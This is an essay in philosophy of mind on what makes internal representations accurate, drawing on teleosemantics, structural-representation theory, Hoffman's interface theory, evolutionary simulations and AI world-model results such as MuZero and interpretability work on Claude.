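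Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, objects that combining Millikan's idea with the core of teleosemantics makes every representation both descriptive and directive, which removes one of the main reasons for the idea. This is a problem for Millikan's classification, but it doesn't help the mirror view. If every representation had a directive side, none would be neutral, but the descriptive side of each could still be true or false.

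### Why guiding action is not enough

Some philosophers go further and hold that a state is a representation because it guides action. Gładziejewski discusses two such theories. For Mark Bickhard, a living thing has to choose among actions that each help it survive only under certain conditions. A state that prepares an action represents the conditions under which that action would work. For Michael Anderson and Gregg Rosenberg, a state represents a thing if the system standardly uses it to guide actions towards that thing. Neither theory requires a representation to correspond to what it represents, so an accurate representation would be little more than one that leads to successful action.

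Gładziejewski agrees that representations guide action but denies that this is what makes them representations. One of his counterexamples is a simulated creature, built by Randall Beer and controlled by a small neural network, that evolved to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. Beer analysed the network and found no model of the surroundings and no state that was reliably and exclusively active for either shape. Yet patterns of activity in the middle layer compete to produce catching or avoiding, and each action succeeds only under certain conditions. The patterns therefore seem to count as representations under Bickhard's theory, although Beer could explain the creature completely without referring to representations.

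Anderson and Rosenberg use the example of a frog whose neurons respond to flies and trigger a snap of the tongue. To show that this is more than a chain of causes, they point out that the neurons can respond when there is no fly, as they do to bits of paper, and that the frog can snap in the wrong place. After a certain operation, its nerves regrow so that it snaps at the mirror image of the fly's position. Gładziejewski replies that the paper and the fly share the properties that trigger the neurons, since both are small, dark and moving. The operation is like rewiring a light switch so that it turns on a different lamp, which does not show that the switch represents lamps.

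Bickhard also argues from how animals detect errors. An animal can't step outside its own states to compare them with the world, because it would need a further state to make the comparison, and another to check that one. It can, however, notice that an action has failed. Gładziejewski accepts this account of error detection, but a failed action reveals a false representation only if a representation guided the action.

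To show what is missing, Gładziejewski imagines three people crossing an unfamiliar city. One follows a local, another follows a trail of little red balls, and the third uses a map. Only the third relies on a match between the structure of their guide and the structure of the city, so although all three can get lost, only the third can conclude that the map was wrong. Gładziejewski therefore proposes a two-factor theory, in which a representation guides action and its success in doing so depends, not by accident, on how well its structure corresponds to that of what it represents.

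The red balls are a harder case than he suggests, because the trail also has to lead to the right place, and a single misplaced ball would send the walker the wrong way. The difference seems to be that someone following the trail only has to find the next ball, whereas someone with a map can choose a route before setting off and work out another if a street is closed.

### Correspondence as a cause

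Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, defend the claim that a match between an internal structure and its target can cause a system to succeed. They use James Woodward's theory of causation, which says that X causes Y if there are circumstances in which changing only X would change Y. So if increasing the degree of match improves the system's performance and reducing it worsens performance, the match is a cause of the system's success.

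Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's main example is the rat. Cells in its hippocampus, a part of the brain, become active at particular places, and the closer two cells' places are, the more the cells tend to be active together. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine putting a rat in a maze it knows and distorting these relations by a measured amount. They predict that the rat will find food less often, in proportion to the distortion. This is a thought experiment, so it describes possible evidence for their claim but provides none.

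A sceptic can object that the experimenter changes only the rat's brain, so the brain's structure must cause the behaviour and its match with the maze has no effect. The reply is that the structure of the inner map determines where the rat turns, but whether turning left leads to food depends on the maze. If the experimenter changed the map and rebuilt the maze to fit, the rat would behave differently but find food just as well. So the general rule for success, which holds across mazes, is about the match between map and maze rather than the map's structure alone.

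Like Bosch and colleagues, they think that more detail helps only up to a point, partly because it takes more resources. They also mention overfitting, in which a statistical model fits its data so closely that it predicts new cases badly. But an overfitted model has picked up chance features of its sample that don't hold more widely, so it isn't really a case of too much accuracy about the world. The resources that detail requires are the better reason to expect simplified maps.

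### A robot and four rooms

In a small example, four rooms, A, B, C and D, lie in a line from left to right, 10 metres apart. A delivery robot stores a position for each room. To make a trip, it subtracts its current room's stored position from its destination's and drives the resulting distance, to the right if the number is positive and to the left if negative. It cannot detect where it ends up. There are 12 possible trips, three from each room, so we can count how many succeed.

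With the correct positions, 0, 10, 20 and 30, all 12 trips succeed. If B and C are swapped in the map, so that B is at 20 and C at 10, only the trips between A and D still work, because those are the only two rooms the map has in the right places. To get from A to B, the robot drives 20 metres to the right and arrives at C. To get from B to C, it computes 10 − 20 = −10 and drives left to A.

Next, suppose an engineer restores the order and reverses the whole map, so that A is at 30 and D at 0. To get from A to B, the robot computes 20 − 30 = −10, drives left and hits the end wall. Every trip fails, but if the engineer also reverses the steering, so that a positive number means left, all 12 succeed again.

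| Stored positions of A, B, C, D | A positive number means | Successful trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, 30 | right | 12 |
| 5, 15, 25, 35 | right | 12 |
| 0, 10, 25, 30 | right | 6 |
| 0, 20, 10, 30 | right | 2 |
| 30, 20, 10, 0 | right | 0 |
| 30, 20, 10, 0 | left | 12 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30 | left | 0 |

The first four rows fit Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's claim well. Moving every room by 5 metres spoils no trips, because the robot uses only the differences between positions. Misplacing C alone spoils the six trips that begin or end there, and swapping two rooms spoils ten.

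The reversed map is more awkward for Gładziejewski and Miłkowski. It has the distance between every pair of rooms exactly right, yet with the original steering the robot never succeeds. So the match between the map and the corridor doesn't by itself determine how well the robot does. Its success depends on the match between the corridor and the map as the steering uses it. They can accept this, since they are interested in similarity that a system exploits, but then one can't measure the relevant similarity without looking at the consumer, which here is the steering.

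Accuracy, then, belongs to the map together with its consumer, as with the faulty thermometer and its controller. If only the map or only its consumer is reversed, calling the map the backward one is arbitrary, because the engineer can fix the problem by reversing either. The same map can also be accurate for one consumer and inaccurate for another. Suppose the robot has a screen that shows visitors the way to each room and reads positive numbers as right. With the map and the steering both reversed, the robot delivers every parcel correctly, but the screen sends every visitor the wrong way. Many later parts of a neural network can read the same activations, so researchers who ask whether an activation pattern is accurate may need to specify for which part.

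However clever the steering system is, it can't make just any map accurate. If it contained a table with the right movement for each of the 12 trips, every trip would succeed with any map, even a blank one. The map would be neither accurate nor inaccurate for the robot, because the robot wouldn't be using it. Reversed steering does use the map, since it works with a reversed map of any corridor but fails if that map contains a mistake.

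Yetman uses a similar case to argue that we shouldn't define representation by success. Someone who reads a good map of Toronto with the compass pointing the wrong way will fail reliably, but it would be odd to say that they have no map. The rows with no successes support this, because the robot with the reversed map makes the same mistake every time, and we can predict where it will go from its map and steering. A structure can therefore play a representational role even when the combination it belongs to is thoroughly inaccurate.

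### Is correspondence too cheap?

Four evenly spaced rooms have the same structure as four evenly spaced fence posts or four successive hours. If matching structure were enough for representation, the robot's map would represent all of these, and nearly everything would represent nearly everything else. The two-factor theory avoids this by counting only the matches that the system's success depends on. The robot's deliveries depend on its map matching the rooms, not the fence posts.

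Alex Morgan raised a subtler version of the worry in 2014. Many thermostats contain a metal strip that bends with the temperature. Its shape at 33 degrees is closer to its shape at 34 than to its shape at 17, so the shapes match the temperatures in structure, and the thermostat works because of how the strip bends. Perhaps, then, every detector is a tiny map. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply with another imaginary intervention, which changes the strip's shape at 33 degrees to one closer to its shape at 17, but lets the new shape still put the furnace into the right state for 33 degrees. The thermostat works as before, so its success didn't depend on the relations among the shapes. A map's success does depend on such relations, as the robot with B and C swapped demonstrates.

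The reply depends on an unusual thermostat, because the relations among the strip's shapes have no effect only if the consumer, here the furnace, responds to each shape separately. In an ordinary thermostat, the strip closes an electrical contact when it bends past a certain point, so a strip that took one of its cold-temperature shapes at 33 degrees would turn on the heating in a hot room. The parts of a neural network are often more like the ordinary thermostat. Each layer takes weighted sums of the activations before it, so similar activations tend to produce similar results. In such networks, the difference between detectors and maps may be a matter of degree.

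Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also draw the line another way, by whether a process can run partly on its own or only in response to current input. A commuter who turns left at the church every morning responds to the streets as they come, while a stranger with satellite navigation follows a device that can calculate tomorrow's journey with the car still in the garage. Rats seem to have a similar ability. Their place cells can fire in sequences that correspond to routes while the animal is asleep or planning, with no movement for the cells to respond to. A thermostat, by contrast, can't calculate its response to 33 degrees before the room gets that hot. Most real systems need to respond to input as well as run on their own, since a navigation device with no outside signal would soon lose track of the car.

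### Plans that make themselves true

The robot's map has to fit the corridor, but some internal states bring about what they represent. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported an example from its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, they found internal activity that corresponded to the word "rabbit", and the line it then wrote ended in "rabbit". When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted activity for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but didn't rhyme.

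The interventions suggest that the state works as a plan. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* distinguishes descriptions from directives by the consumer's job. The consumer of a description can do its job only if the world already matches the content, while the consumer of a directive has the job of making the world match. If the "rabbit" state is active but the line ends in "habit", the plan is unfulfilled rather than false.

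Predicting an outcome well is therefore not enough to show that a state describes it accurately. The "rabbit" state may predict the end of the line very well, but a thermostat's dial also predicts the temperature of a room, because it controls the heating. If the boiler breaks, the dial stays at 20 while the reading on a thermometer falls. To tell a plan from a description, an experimenter has to change the outcome by some other route and see whether the state changes too. With the couplet, the experimenter could force the model to write a few words that rule out "rabbit" and check whether the activity for "rabbit" fades. If the activity stayed the same, it would look like a plan rather than a description.

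A state can also direct behaviour and describe the world at the same time. Millikan thinks that human intentions direct what we do and also describe our future, so that we can plan around it. Someone who intends to be in Paris on Friday will turn down a dinner at home that evening, and if the trip falls through, they will have been wrong about where they would be. The "rabbit" state could also play both roles if some other part of the model used it as information, for instance to answer a question about how the poem will end. Anthropic's interventions show that the state directs the writing, but not whether anything uses it as a description.

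Even a pure plan depends on accurate information. "Rabbit" is a good choice because it rhymes with "grab it", and the model had to get that fact about English pronunciation right. The model carried out the inserted plan for "green", but this spoiled the couplet. So we can assess a plan both by whether the system carries it out and by whether the beliefs or other descriptions behind it are true. Yetman limits the four conditions above to states that are supposed to fit the world, and researchers who test a planning state would need to make a similar distinction.

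### Philosophers who do without content

Enactivists hold that a mind consists in a creature's continuing engagement with its surroundings. Radical enactivists such as Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin deny that basic minds have content that could be true or false. If they are right, it makes no sense to ask whether the states that drive simple behaviour are accurate.

Clark reports a related argument from Tim van Gelder about the governor on a steam engine. The governor has weighted arms that spin with the engine. As the engine speeds up, the arms rise and close a valve, which slows the engine and lowers the arms. The arms' angle and the engine's speed continuously influence each other. Van Gelder thinks "the arms represent the speed" is too simple and one-sided a description of this loop, and that equations for the whole system explain it better.

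He may well be right about the governor. But as Clark says, the claim that a system uses internal representations is an empirical hypothesis, which could be true of one system and false of another. The delivery robot has no such loop, since it uses stored numbers to drive to rooms it can't sense. A language model's text also stays fixed while the model computes the next word, so an argument from constant mutual influence is weaker for the model than for a creature catching circles.

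Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, argue more directly that we can't explain rational behaviour without content. In their example, Alice waits for the 9:05 bus to the university, which she remembers from previous days, but the company cancelled the service yesterday. Waiting won't get her there, so she is either irrational or wrong about the situation, and she is plainly not irrational. Animals can make the same sort of mistake, as when a dog digs for a bone that its owner has taken away.

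An enactivist could accept this description of Alice and still deny that anything in her brain has content. Bielecka and Miłkowski respond that people also learn from mistakes without being aware of it, and that the best explanation of their growing success is that some internal model is becoming more accurate. They draw on Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's theorem from control theory that every optimal controller has a model of what it controls. But they admit that some systems adapt through simple feedback without being sensitive to what a model represents, and that bacteria can follow a chemical trail without representations.

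The argument's weak point is the inference from growing success to growing accuracy, which an enactivist would dispute. To settle the dispute for a particular system, one would have to change its supposed model and see whether performance rises and falls with how closely the model matches the world, as with the rat. Beer's creature would presumably fail this test and the delivery robot would pass it.

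### Does usefulness come first?

Other critics keep the idea of representation but explain it differently. Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, defends pragmatic inferentialism, on which a model represents something because people can use it to draw useful inferences about that thing. At a dinner table, a saltshaker, a pepper mill and a mug can represent the Lithuanian cities of Vilnius, Kaunas and Klaipėda. The pepper mill represents Kaunas for as long as people use it that way, and it would be silly to ask whether it really does. Pesonen thinks we should judge mental models the same way, by whether they are adequate for a purpose, and that accuracy is only one of the things that can make them adequate.

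Scientific practice gives this view some support. A model can be useful even if it includes things that don't exist, as in the fluid simulations that Duede describes, and too much accuracy can make it harder to use. Scientists also move models from one subject to another. For example, social scientists use the Ising model, which physicists developed to study magnets, because its mathematics doesn't determine whether it represents iron or people's opinions.

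A two-factor theorist can agree with the last point. The robot's map would fit any corridor with four rooms 10 metres apart, and it is a map of this corridor because the robot uses it here. The disagreement is over why a model is adequate. Pesonen concedes that in practice a model could hardly support correct and interesting inferences without capturing some important aspect of its target, such as its causal structure, but denies that representation logically requires this. That concession grants most of what Gładziejewski's argument needs. Anyone can declare that the pepper mill is Kaunas, but a guest who plans a journey from the arrangement will go in the wrong direction if the host has put the mill on the wrong side of the saltshaker.

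Robert Brandom's philosophy of language poses a more radical challenge. Many philosophers explain good inference by saying that our thoughts represent the world correctly, but Brandom explains representation through the practice of giving and asking for reasons. On his view, someone who makes a claim takes on a commitment that others can challenge, and must be ready to defend it or give it up. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) applies this view to language models. A model's sentences enter human conversations, but the model takes on no commitments, and only people treat its output as correct or incorrect. Fenoglio holds that this is true however capable the model is, and that no test of its behaviour could show otherwise, because the question is whether it has a position in a practice where others can hold it to account. If correctness comes only from people, it may seem a mistake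 to call a state inside the model right or wrong.

This confuses who sets a standard with what determines whether something meets it. People decided that the robot should deliver parcels and what counts as arriving at room B, but they don't decide whether a map with B and C swapped will get it there. Fenoglio allows something similar for language models, accepting that experiments on their internal states can reveal causes and denying only that they reveal commitments. Accuracy for a stated purpose requires that a structure match the world and that the network use it, and a network can meet both conditions without being answerable to anyone.

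A follower of Brandom could still ask why the map is supposed to match the distances between rooms, since something that merely causes behaviour isn't supposed to match anything. For the robot, the answer is easy, because its designers gave it the map for that purpose. The question is harder for a direction in a language model's activations, which developed during training without anyone designing it.

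## Does selection for usefulness lead towards the truth or away from it?

Training selects among possible directions in a language model's activations, without anyone designing them, by keeping changes to the weights that reduce the loss. Natural selection similarly favours senses that help animals survive and breed. Neither process selects for accuracy directly. On the two-factor theory, selection for usefulness still usually produces accuracy, because a map that matches the world guides action better than one that doesn't. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues instead that selection for usefulness generally leads away from accurate perception.

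### The desktop and the frog

Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop. A blue rectangular icon helps someone open a file, but there is no blue rectangle inside the computer, and a screen that showed the state of the circuits would be useless for writing a letter. According to *Objects of consciousness* (2014), which sets out his interface theory of perception, a lion is a similar icon. Something in the world triggers the experience of a lion but almost surely doesn't resemble one. *Interfacing consciousness* makes the same claim about apples, and says the probability that an apple is really there, however one observes it, is "almost certainly zero".

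One objection, printed with *Objects of consciousness*, is that perceiving the truth improves fitness when a hungry tiger is charging. A defender could answer that it is also wise not to drag an important file's icon to the bin, even if the icon looks nothing like the file. The theory allows that perceptions carry useful information but denies that their structure matches the structure of the world.

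*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) opposes the theory, but explains it with an imaginary frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. If the frog has just a few possible percepts, it would do better to use one for pools that suit its eggs and another for pools that don't than to use them to sort pools from fresh to salty. Because the second percept groups the freshest pools with the saltiest, the frog's percepts don't preserve the order of the salt levels, and the structural correspondence is lost.

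Hoffman's group calls percepts of this kind non-veridical, meaning that they don't faithfully depict the world. But if the frog uses the first percept only to decide where to lay eggs, its content is presumably something like "eggs will hatch here", which is true of the pools that trigger it. A pool is suitable only for a certain kind of animal, like the passable gap in Millikan's account of perception, but its suitability is still a fact. So the frog's percept may well be accurate, even though it is not neutral and is a poor guide to salt.

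### What happens when information costs something

*Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) tested the theory with simulated games. In the simplest game, two players choose in turn among three territories, each with between 1 and 100 units of food. A strategy that earns more becomes more common in the next generation. The "truth" strategy perceives the exact amount of food, which takes about 6.6 bits per territory. The "simple" strategy perceives only green or red, depending on whether the amount is above a threshold, which takes 1 bit. Perceiving more takes longer, so the simple player chooses first. Each bit also uses energy, which is subtracted from the player's payoff. For most thresholds, the simple strategy drove the truth strategy to extinction unless each bit used very little energy.

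This result is less damaging to realism than it sounds. Every green territory has more food than every red one, so the simple strategy is accurate but coarse. Few realists think animals perceive everything in full detail. Even with no penalty for using more information, adding evenly spaced categories stopped increasing the payoff after about ten boundaries.

Mark and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which a territory was most valuable with 50 units of the resource and less valuable with more or fewer, as with salt for the frog. Three strategies competed. The truth strategy again perceived exact amounts. An ordered strategy had three percepts, for low, medium and high amounts. An interface strategy also had three percepts, but for good, middling and poor amounts, so very low and very high amounts looked alike. The table gives each strategy's average payoff against an opponent that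 used the interface strategy.

| Strategy | Payoff when information is free | Payoff when exact perception costs 10% of truth's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 64.5 | 58.0 |
| Interface | 61.8 | 61.4 |
| Ordered | 59.1 | 58.7 |

In these games, exact perception died out because of the payoff deducted for the information it needed. When nothing was deducted, the truth strategy won. The interface strategy took over once the deduction exceeded about 4.3% of the truth strategy's payoff. That threshold fell to 2.8% with thirty territories to choose from, and to 0.5% with thirty resources in each territory.

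The comparison between the interface and the ordered strategy is better evidence for Hoffman. Both strategies have the same number of percepts and the same deduction for using them, yet the interface scores higher however large the deduction is. For a creature with few percepts and a single need, preserving the order of the world is a handicap. Mark and colleagues claim only that selection can drive truthful strategies to extinction. They also point out that their environments never change and that their players keep the same strategy for life.

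False perceptions can evolve even when accuracy requires no extra resources. *Evolving useful delusions* (Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz, 2014) simulated 500 agents, each with three neighbours, who repeatedly chose whether to help a neighbour at a loss to themselves. The agents inherited beliefs about the payoffs and acted rationally on them, while the true payoffs determined who reproduced. When the benefit of help was about 4.3 times the helper's loss, no agent ended up with the correct view of the game, and most came to believe that helping was in their own interest. When the benefit was only about 2.1 times the loss, most agents evolved roughly correct beliefs.

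The agents in the friendlier world were wrong about what a single act of help would bring them. But helpers tended to end up with helpful neighbours, so their inherited "payoffs" may have been closer to the truth about which behaviour spreads through such a population. These inherited beliefs were about how good an outcome was, whereas the agents learned how often their partners cooperated from experience, by ordinary Bayesian updating.

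### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, gave the argument a general mathematical form. Their theorem compares two ways of using the same sensations. For any sensation x, an animal can work out the probability of each state of the world w by Bayes' rule:

P(w | x) = P(x | w) P(w) / P(x)

The proof assumes that both strategies have the right prior probabilities P(w), know how likely each state is to cause each sensation, and know the fitness f(w) that each state would bring. The "Truth" strategy finds the most probable state for each sensation on offer, and chooses the sensation whose most probable state has the highest fitness. The "Fitness-only" strategy averages over all the states, weighting each by its probability, and chooses the sensation with the highest average:

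F(x) = Σ f(w) P(w | x)

In the worked example, an animal must choose between two foods, one that causes sensation x₁ and one that causes x₂. There are three kinds of food.

| Food | Prior probability | Chance of causing x₁ | Chance of causing x₂ | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| Medium | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| Plain | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

A food that causes x₁ is most likely medium (probability 9/13), and one that causes x₂ is most likely plain (probability 9/15). The Truth strategy compares the fitness values of medium and plain food, 4 and 3, and picks x₁. But the food is rich one time in five when it causes x₂, and only one time in thirteen when it causes x₁. The average fitness is 6.6 for x₂ and 5 for x₁, so Truth always picks the option with the lower average fitness.

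According to the theorem, for a fitness function and prior probabilities drawn at random from all the possible ones, Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth with a probability of at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of possible sensations. This lower bound is 50% for 5 sensations and 98% for 101. Truth can at best tie, because Fitness-only always makes the choice with the highest expected fitness. The rest of the proof estimates how often the two strategies make the same choice, and in effect it treats their choices as unrelated. That assumption is doubtful when sensations are precise. If each sensation has only one possible cause, the most probable state is the only possible one, and the two strategies always agree.

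The bigger problem is that both strategies in the theorem rely on the same probabilities about the world, and the winner, Fitness-only, makes fuller use of them. Truth uses only the most likely state of the world, which is like leaving an umbrella at home because the chance of rain is only 40%. Fitness-only factors in that 40% chance. Its probabilities are accurate by the standard of calibration, since the proof stipulates that they are correct. The theorem is therefore a good argument against acting on one's best guess alone, but most Bayesians would reject that policy anyway.

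Prakash and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion. The abstract of the journal version of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021) makes the result conditional on the assumption that perception infers states of the objective world. They think this assumption is mistaken, and that perception makes its inferences in a space of representations that need not match the world's structure at all. The animal in the example certainly doesn't have to compute any probabilities about food, since it could inherit the two numbers 5 and 6.6.

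But those two numbers apply to only one fitness function. Suppose the animal has eaten its fill of rich food, whose fitness drops from 20 to 1. The averages are now about 3.5 for x₁ and 2.8 for x₂, so x₁ has become the better choice, and an animal with only the two inherited numbers would choose wrongly. Prakash and colleagues reply to a similar worry, correctly, that the theorem holds at every moment for whatever the fitness function is then. But to find the new averages, the animal needs either the probabilities of the three foods or another pair of inherited numbers for each new need.

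### Four states and three questions

*When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, studies a world small enough to check every way of perceiving it. The world has four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, which we can think of as four levels of salt, from none to a lot. Each way of perceiving it sorts the states into groups, and the paper lists all 15 ways of doing so.

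A code that keeps only the first bit groups 00 with 01 and 10 with 11. It holds 1 bit of information, and someone who sees only the code can always identify the first bit. Another code merges 00 with 10 and keeps 01 and 11 separate. Half the time it identifies the state exactly, which is worth 2 bits, and half the time it leaves two possibilities, which is worth 1 bit, so it holds 1.5 bits on average. But 00 and 10 have different first bits, so one can only guess within the merged group, and the best possible accuracy for the first bit is 75%.

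| Groups | Information | What is the first bit? | What is the second bit? | Do the bits differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {00, 01} {10, 11} | 1 bit | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| {00, 11} {01, 10} | 1 bit | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| {00, 10} {01} {11} | 1.5 bits | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| {00} {01} {10} {11} | 2 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second row shows the percept a frog uses for laying eggs, which separates the two middle levels from the two extremes. It works perfectly for that purpose, but the frog can't use it to tell fresh water from salty.

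The 1-bit code beats the 1.5-bit code on the first question because it keeps the right distinction, not because it holds less information. Splitting one of a code's groups never lowers the best possible score, because one can always give both halves the same answer as before. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues made all 135 comparisons of this kind, and the finer code scored higher in 90 and the same in 45. Discarding distinctions can be worthwhile only if keeping them carries a penalty, which fits the result that truth won in Mark and colleagues' games when information carried no penalty.

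When questions can be about either bit, only the full code is always right. Whether it is worth using depends on how often each question comes up. If 90% of the questions are about the first bit, a code that keeps only that bit is right 95% of the time, so keeping the second bit is worthwhile only if the burden of doing so lowers the success rate by less than 5 percentage points. If the two questions are equally common, the 1-bit code is right only 75% of the time, and the full code is worth using even if that burden lowers the success rate by up to 25 points.

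The last column of the table helps to explain a reply that the philosopher Manolo Martínez made to Hoffman in 2019. Either bit alone is worthless for judging whether the bits differ, since learning that the first bit is 1 leaves the chance that they differ at one half. Suppose an animal gets the first bit by smell and the second by sight, and its survival depends on whether they differ. A sense of smell tuned directly to fitness would have nothing to register. Each sense has to track its own fact about the world before the animal can combine the two. Martínez argued that where useful information comes in complementary pieces like this, selection for usefulness favours signals that track objective facts. Selection need not preserve those facts at later stages of processing, though, because an animal with only this one need could forget both bits after combining them and keep the answer.

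Angelucci and colleagues, in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, add that environments change. In their model, an organism that picks up apparently useless information about its surroundings does better, up to a point, than one that doesn't, even if both use the same number of bits.

### Many goals and one pair of eyes

Berke and colleagues suppose that the frog also needs to eat, and that the most nutritious fly larvae live in fresh water. A frog that can't tell fresh pools from very salty ones can still choose good places to lay eggs, but it will be bad at finding food. It could do both if pools looked different to it depending on what it wanted, but Berke and colleagues doubt that human perception works like this. People who have measured the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still see one as longer, and a stick looks the same whether someone wants firewood or a weapon. They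 acknowledge that psychologists disagree about how far goals influence perception, so they limit their argument to perceptual systems that stay the same when goals change.

Their simulations follow the design Hoffman's group used. Each agent sees each of 11 quantities of a resource as either red or green. Berke and colleagues call an agent's perception veridical if it preserves order, for instance if quantities 1 to 5 look red and 6 to 11 look green. About 1% of the 2,048 possible colourings are veridical. In each generation, 1,000 agents made 100 choices, and their payoffs determined how many offspring they had. An agent's colouring stayed fixed for life, but the agent always knew its current goal and could prefer red for one goal and green for another. Berke and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of goals.

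With one goal, an order-preserving colouring ended up the most common in only 8% of the simulations, much as Hoffman would predict. That share rose to 12% with 5 goals, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. With 2,000 goals, 82% of all the agents divided the quantities almost exactly in the middle.

The four-state example suggests why a few goals had so little effect. If a frog can store only one bit and divides its time equally between laying eggs and looking for fresh water, the order-preserving code and the egg-laying code are both right 75% of the time. Two goals are enough to make the full code valuable, but they give the order-preserving code no advantage when the frog can't store enough to distinguish all four states.

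The result also depends on the kind of goals. Berke and colleagues drew their payoffs from smooth curves, so neighbouring quantities usually had similar values, and it made sense to give them the same colour. If they had scattered the payoffs over the 11 quantities at random, preserving order would have given a colouring no advantage. Their simulations therefore support the conclusion that many goals favour a representation that preserves the world's structure if the goals themselves depend on that structure. That dependence is a reasonable assumption for size, distance and weight, where small differences mostly have small effects. The representation that evolved was true only in a very coarse sense, since it reduced 11 quantities to one bit.

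Spatial perception may be the clearest case of selection favoring accuracy. Worden (2024), in *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, argues that fitness beats truth only for animals with very few possible actions. For a simple choice, a shortcut may lead to the same action as an accurate model, but an animal with limbs relies on its sense of the space around it for every movement. Worden estimates the selection pressure on an ability by multiplying the number of times an animal uses it by the harm a mistake does, which makes the pressure on spatial perception enormous.

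Outsiders can check some of this evidence more easily than the rest. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues looked for a program that would exactly reproduce the early simulations from Hoffman's group but didn't find one. Berke and colleagues published their code and data, and another researcher, Mattes, reused them in 2026.

### Models that only have to be useful

Engineers have built systems that resemble Hoffman's interface. The best known is DeepMind's MuZero (2020), which learned to play chess, Go, shogi and Atari games without being given the rules to plan with. One part of MuZero turns the current position into a list of numbers. A second part takes this list and a possible move, produces a new list and predicts the immediate reward, which lets MuZero plan several moves ahead. A third part uses each list to predict the value (how well the game is likely to go from there) and the policy (which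 moves deserve consideration). Training rewards MuZero for getting all three predictions right, but doesn't require the lists to contain enough information to redraw the board.

Christopher Grimm and colleagues described the principle behind such systems in 2020 and called it value equivalence. Take a set of policies and a set of functions v that assign a value to each state. A learned model is value equivalent to the real environment if, for every policy and every v in these sets, both give the same answer for

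expected reward + γ × expected v(next state)

where γ is a discount on future rewards. A value-equivalent model can be quite wrong in other respects. Suppose a move leads to state 00 with probability 0.3 and to 01 with probability 0.7, and a model has these probabilities the wrong way round. If value depends only on the first bit, the mistake makes no difference, because the first bit is 0 in both states. If one adds a second value function that depends on the second bit, the model gives the wrong answer.

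Grimm and colleagues proved that this holds in general. As one adds policies and value functions, fewer models remain equivalent to the environment, until only a perfectly accurate one is left. Their proof for learned models parallels the result of Berke and colleagues' simulations. MuZero's training covers relatively few policies and value functions, since it learns one game at a time and mostly sees the consequences of its own play. Jinke He and colleagues reported in *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) that its models are unreliable for judging policies unlike the ones it trained on, as one would expect of models that only had to be right about what mattered during training.

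### Why capable agents must contain a model

MuZero has a component that predicts, but many agents are "model-free" and learn directly which action to take. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model and an agent can keep consulting it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this argument has a limit. If an agent can reliably achieve enough goals that take many steps, then someone who knows only how the agent would act can work out an accurate model of its environment.

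The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can fully observe. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. The probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state never changes. The world model here is an estimate of these probabilities. This is closer to the full sense of "world model" than Li and colleagues' definition, because it includes how the world changes when the agent acts.

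A goal in the theorem is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. A repair robot might have the goal of either performing a series of steps on a machine or finding an engineer and raising the alarm. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its chance of success only has to be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, for every goal of up to n steps. The error in the recovered probability P̂ then satisfies

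|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof tests an agent by giving it either-or goals. Suppose a robot has to press an unreliable door button ten times, and can aim either for the door to open at most six times or for it to open at least seven times. A robot that is good at achieving goals will choose the likelier outcome, and its first action can show us which one that is. Then we move the dividing line. If the robot prefers "at least seven" to "at most six" but prefers "at most seven" to "at least eight", the button probably works about 70% of the time. With a hundred presses, we could draw the line more finely, which is why the bound shrinks as goals get longer.

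For a transition with P = 0.5, an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.075. If the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the bound rises to 0.22 for goals of the same length. It falls back to 0.075 if the agent maintains that tenth on goals of up to 901 steps. So even an agent that usually fails must have learned a lot about its environment if its success rate, relative to the best possible, doesn't drop much as the goals get longer.

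The bound is weak for rare events. If a transition happens once in a thousand tries, the model recovered from the first of these agents could be off by 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. It might put the probability at zero, or at about 1 in 175. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent need not learn such transitions at all, which is a serious gap if the rare event is a disaster.

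They also prove that even a perfect agent's behaviour reveals nothing about the transition probabilities if the agent cares only about the next state. This helps reconcile their theorem with "fitness beats truth". Prakash and colleagues' animals make one choice, collect one payoff and start again, so they are close to the case in which an agent can do without a model. The pressure towards accuracy appears when agents have to carry out sequences of actions for many different goals.

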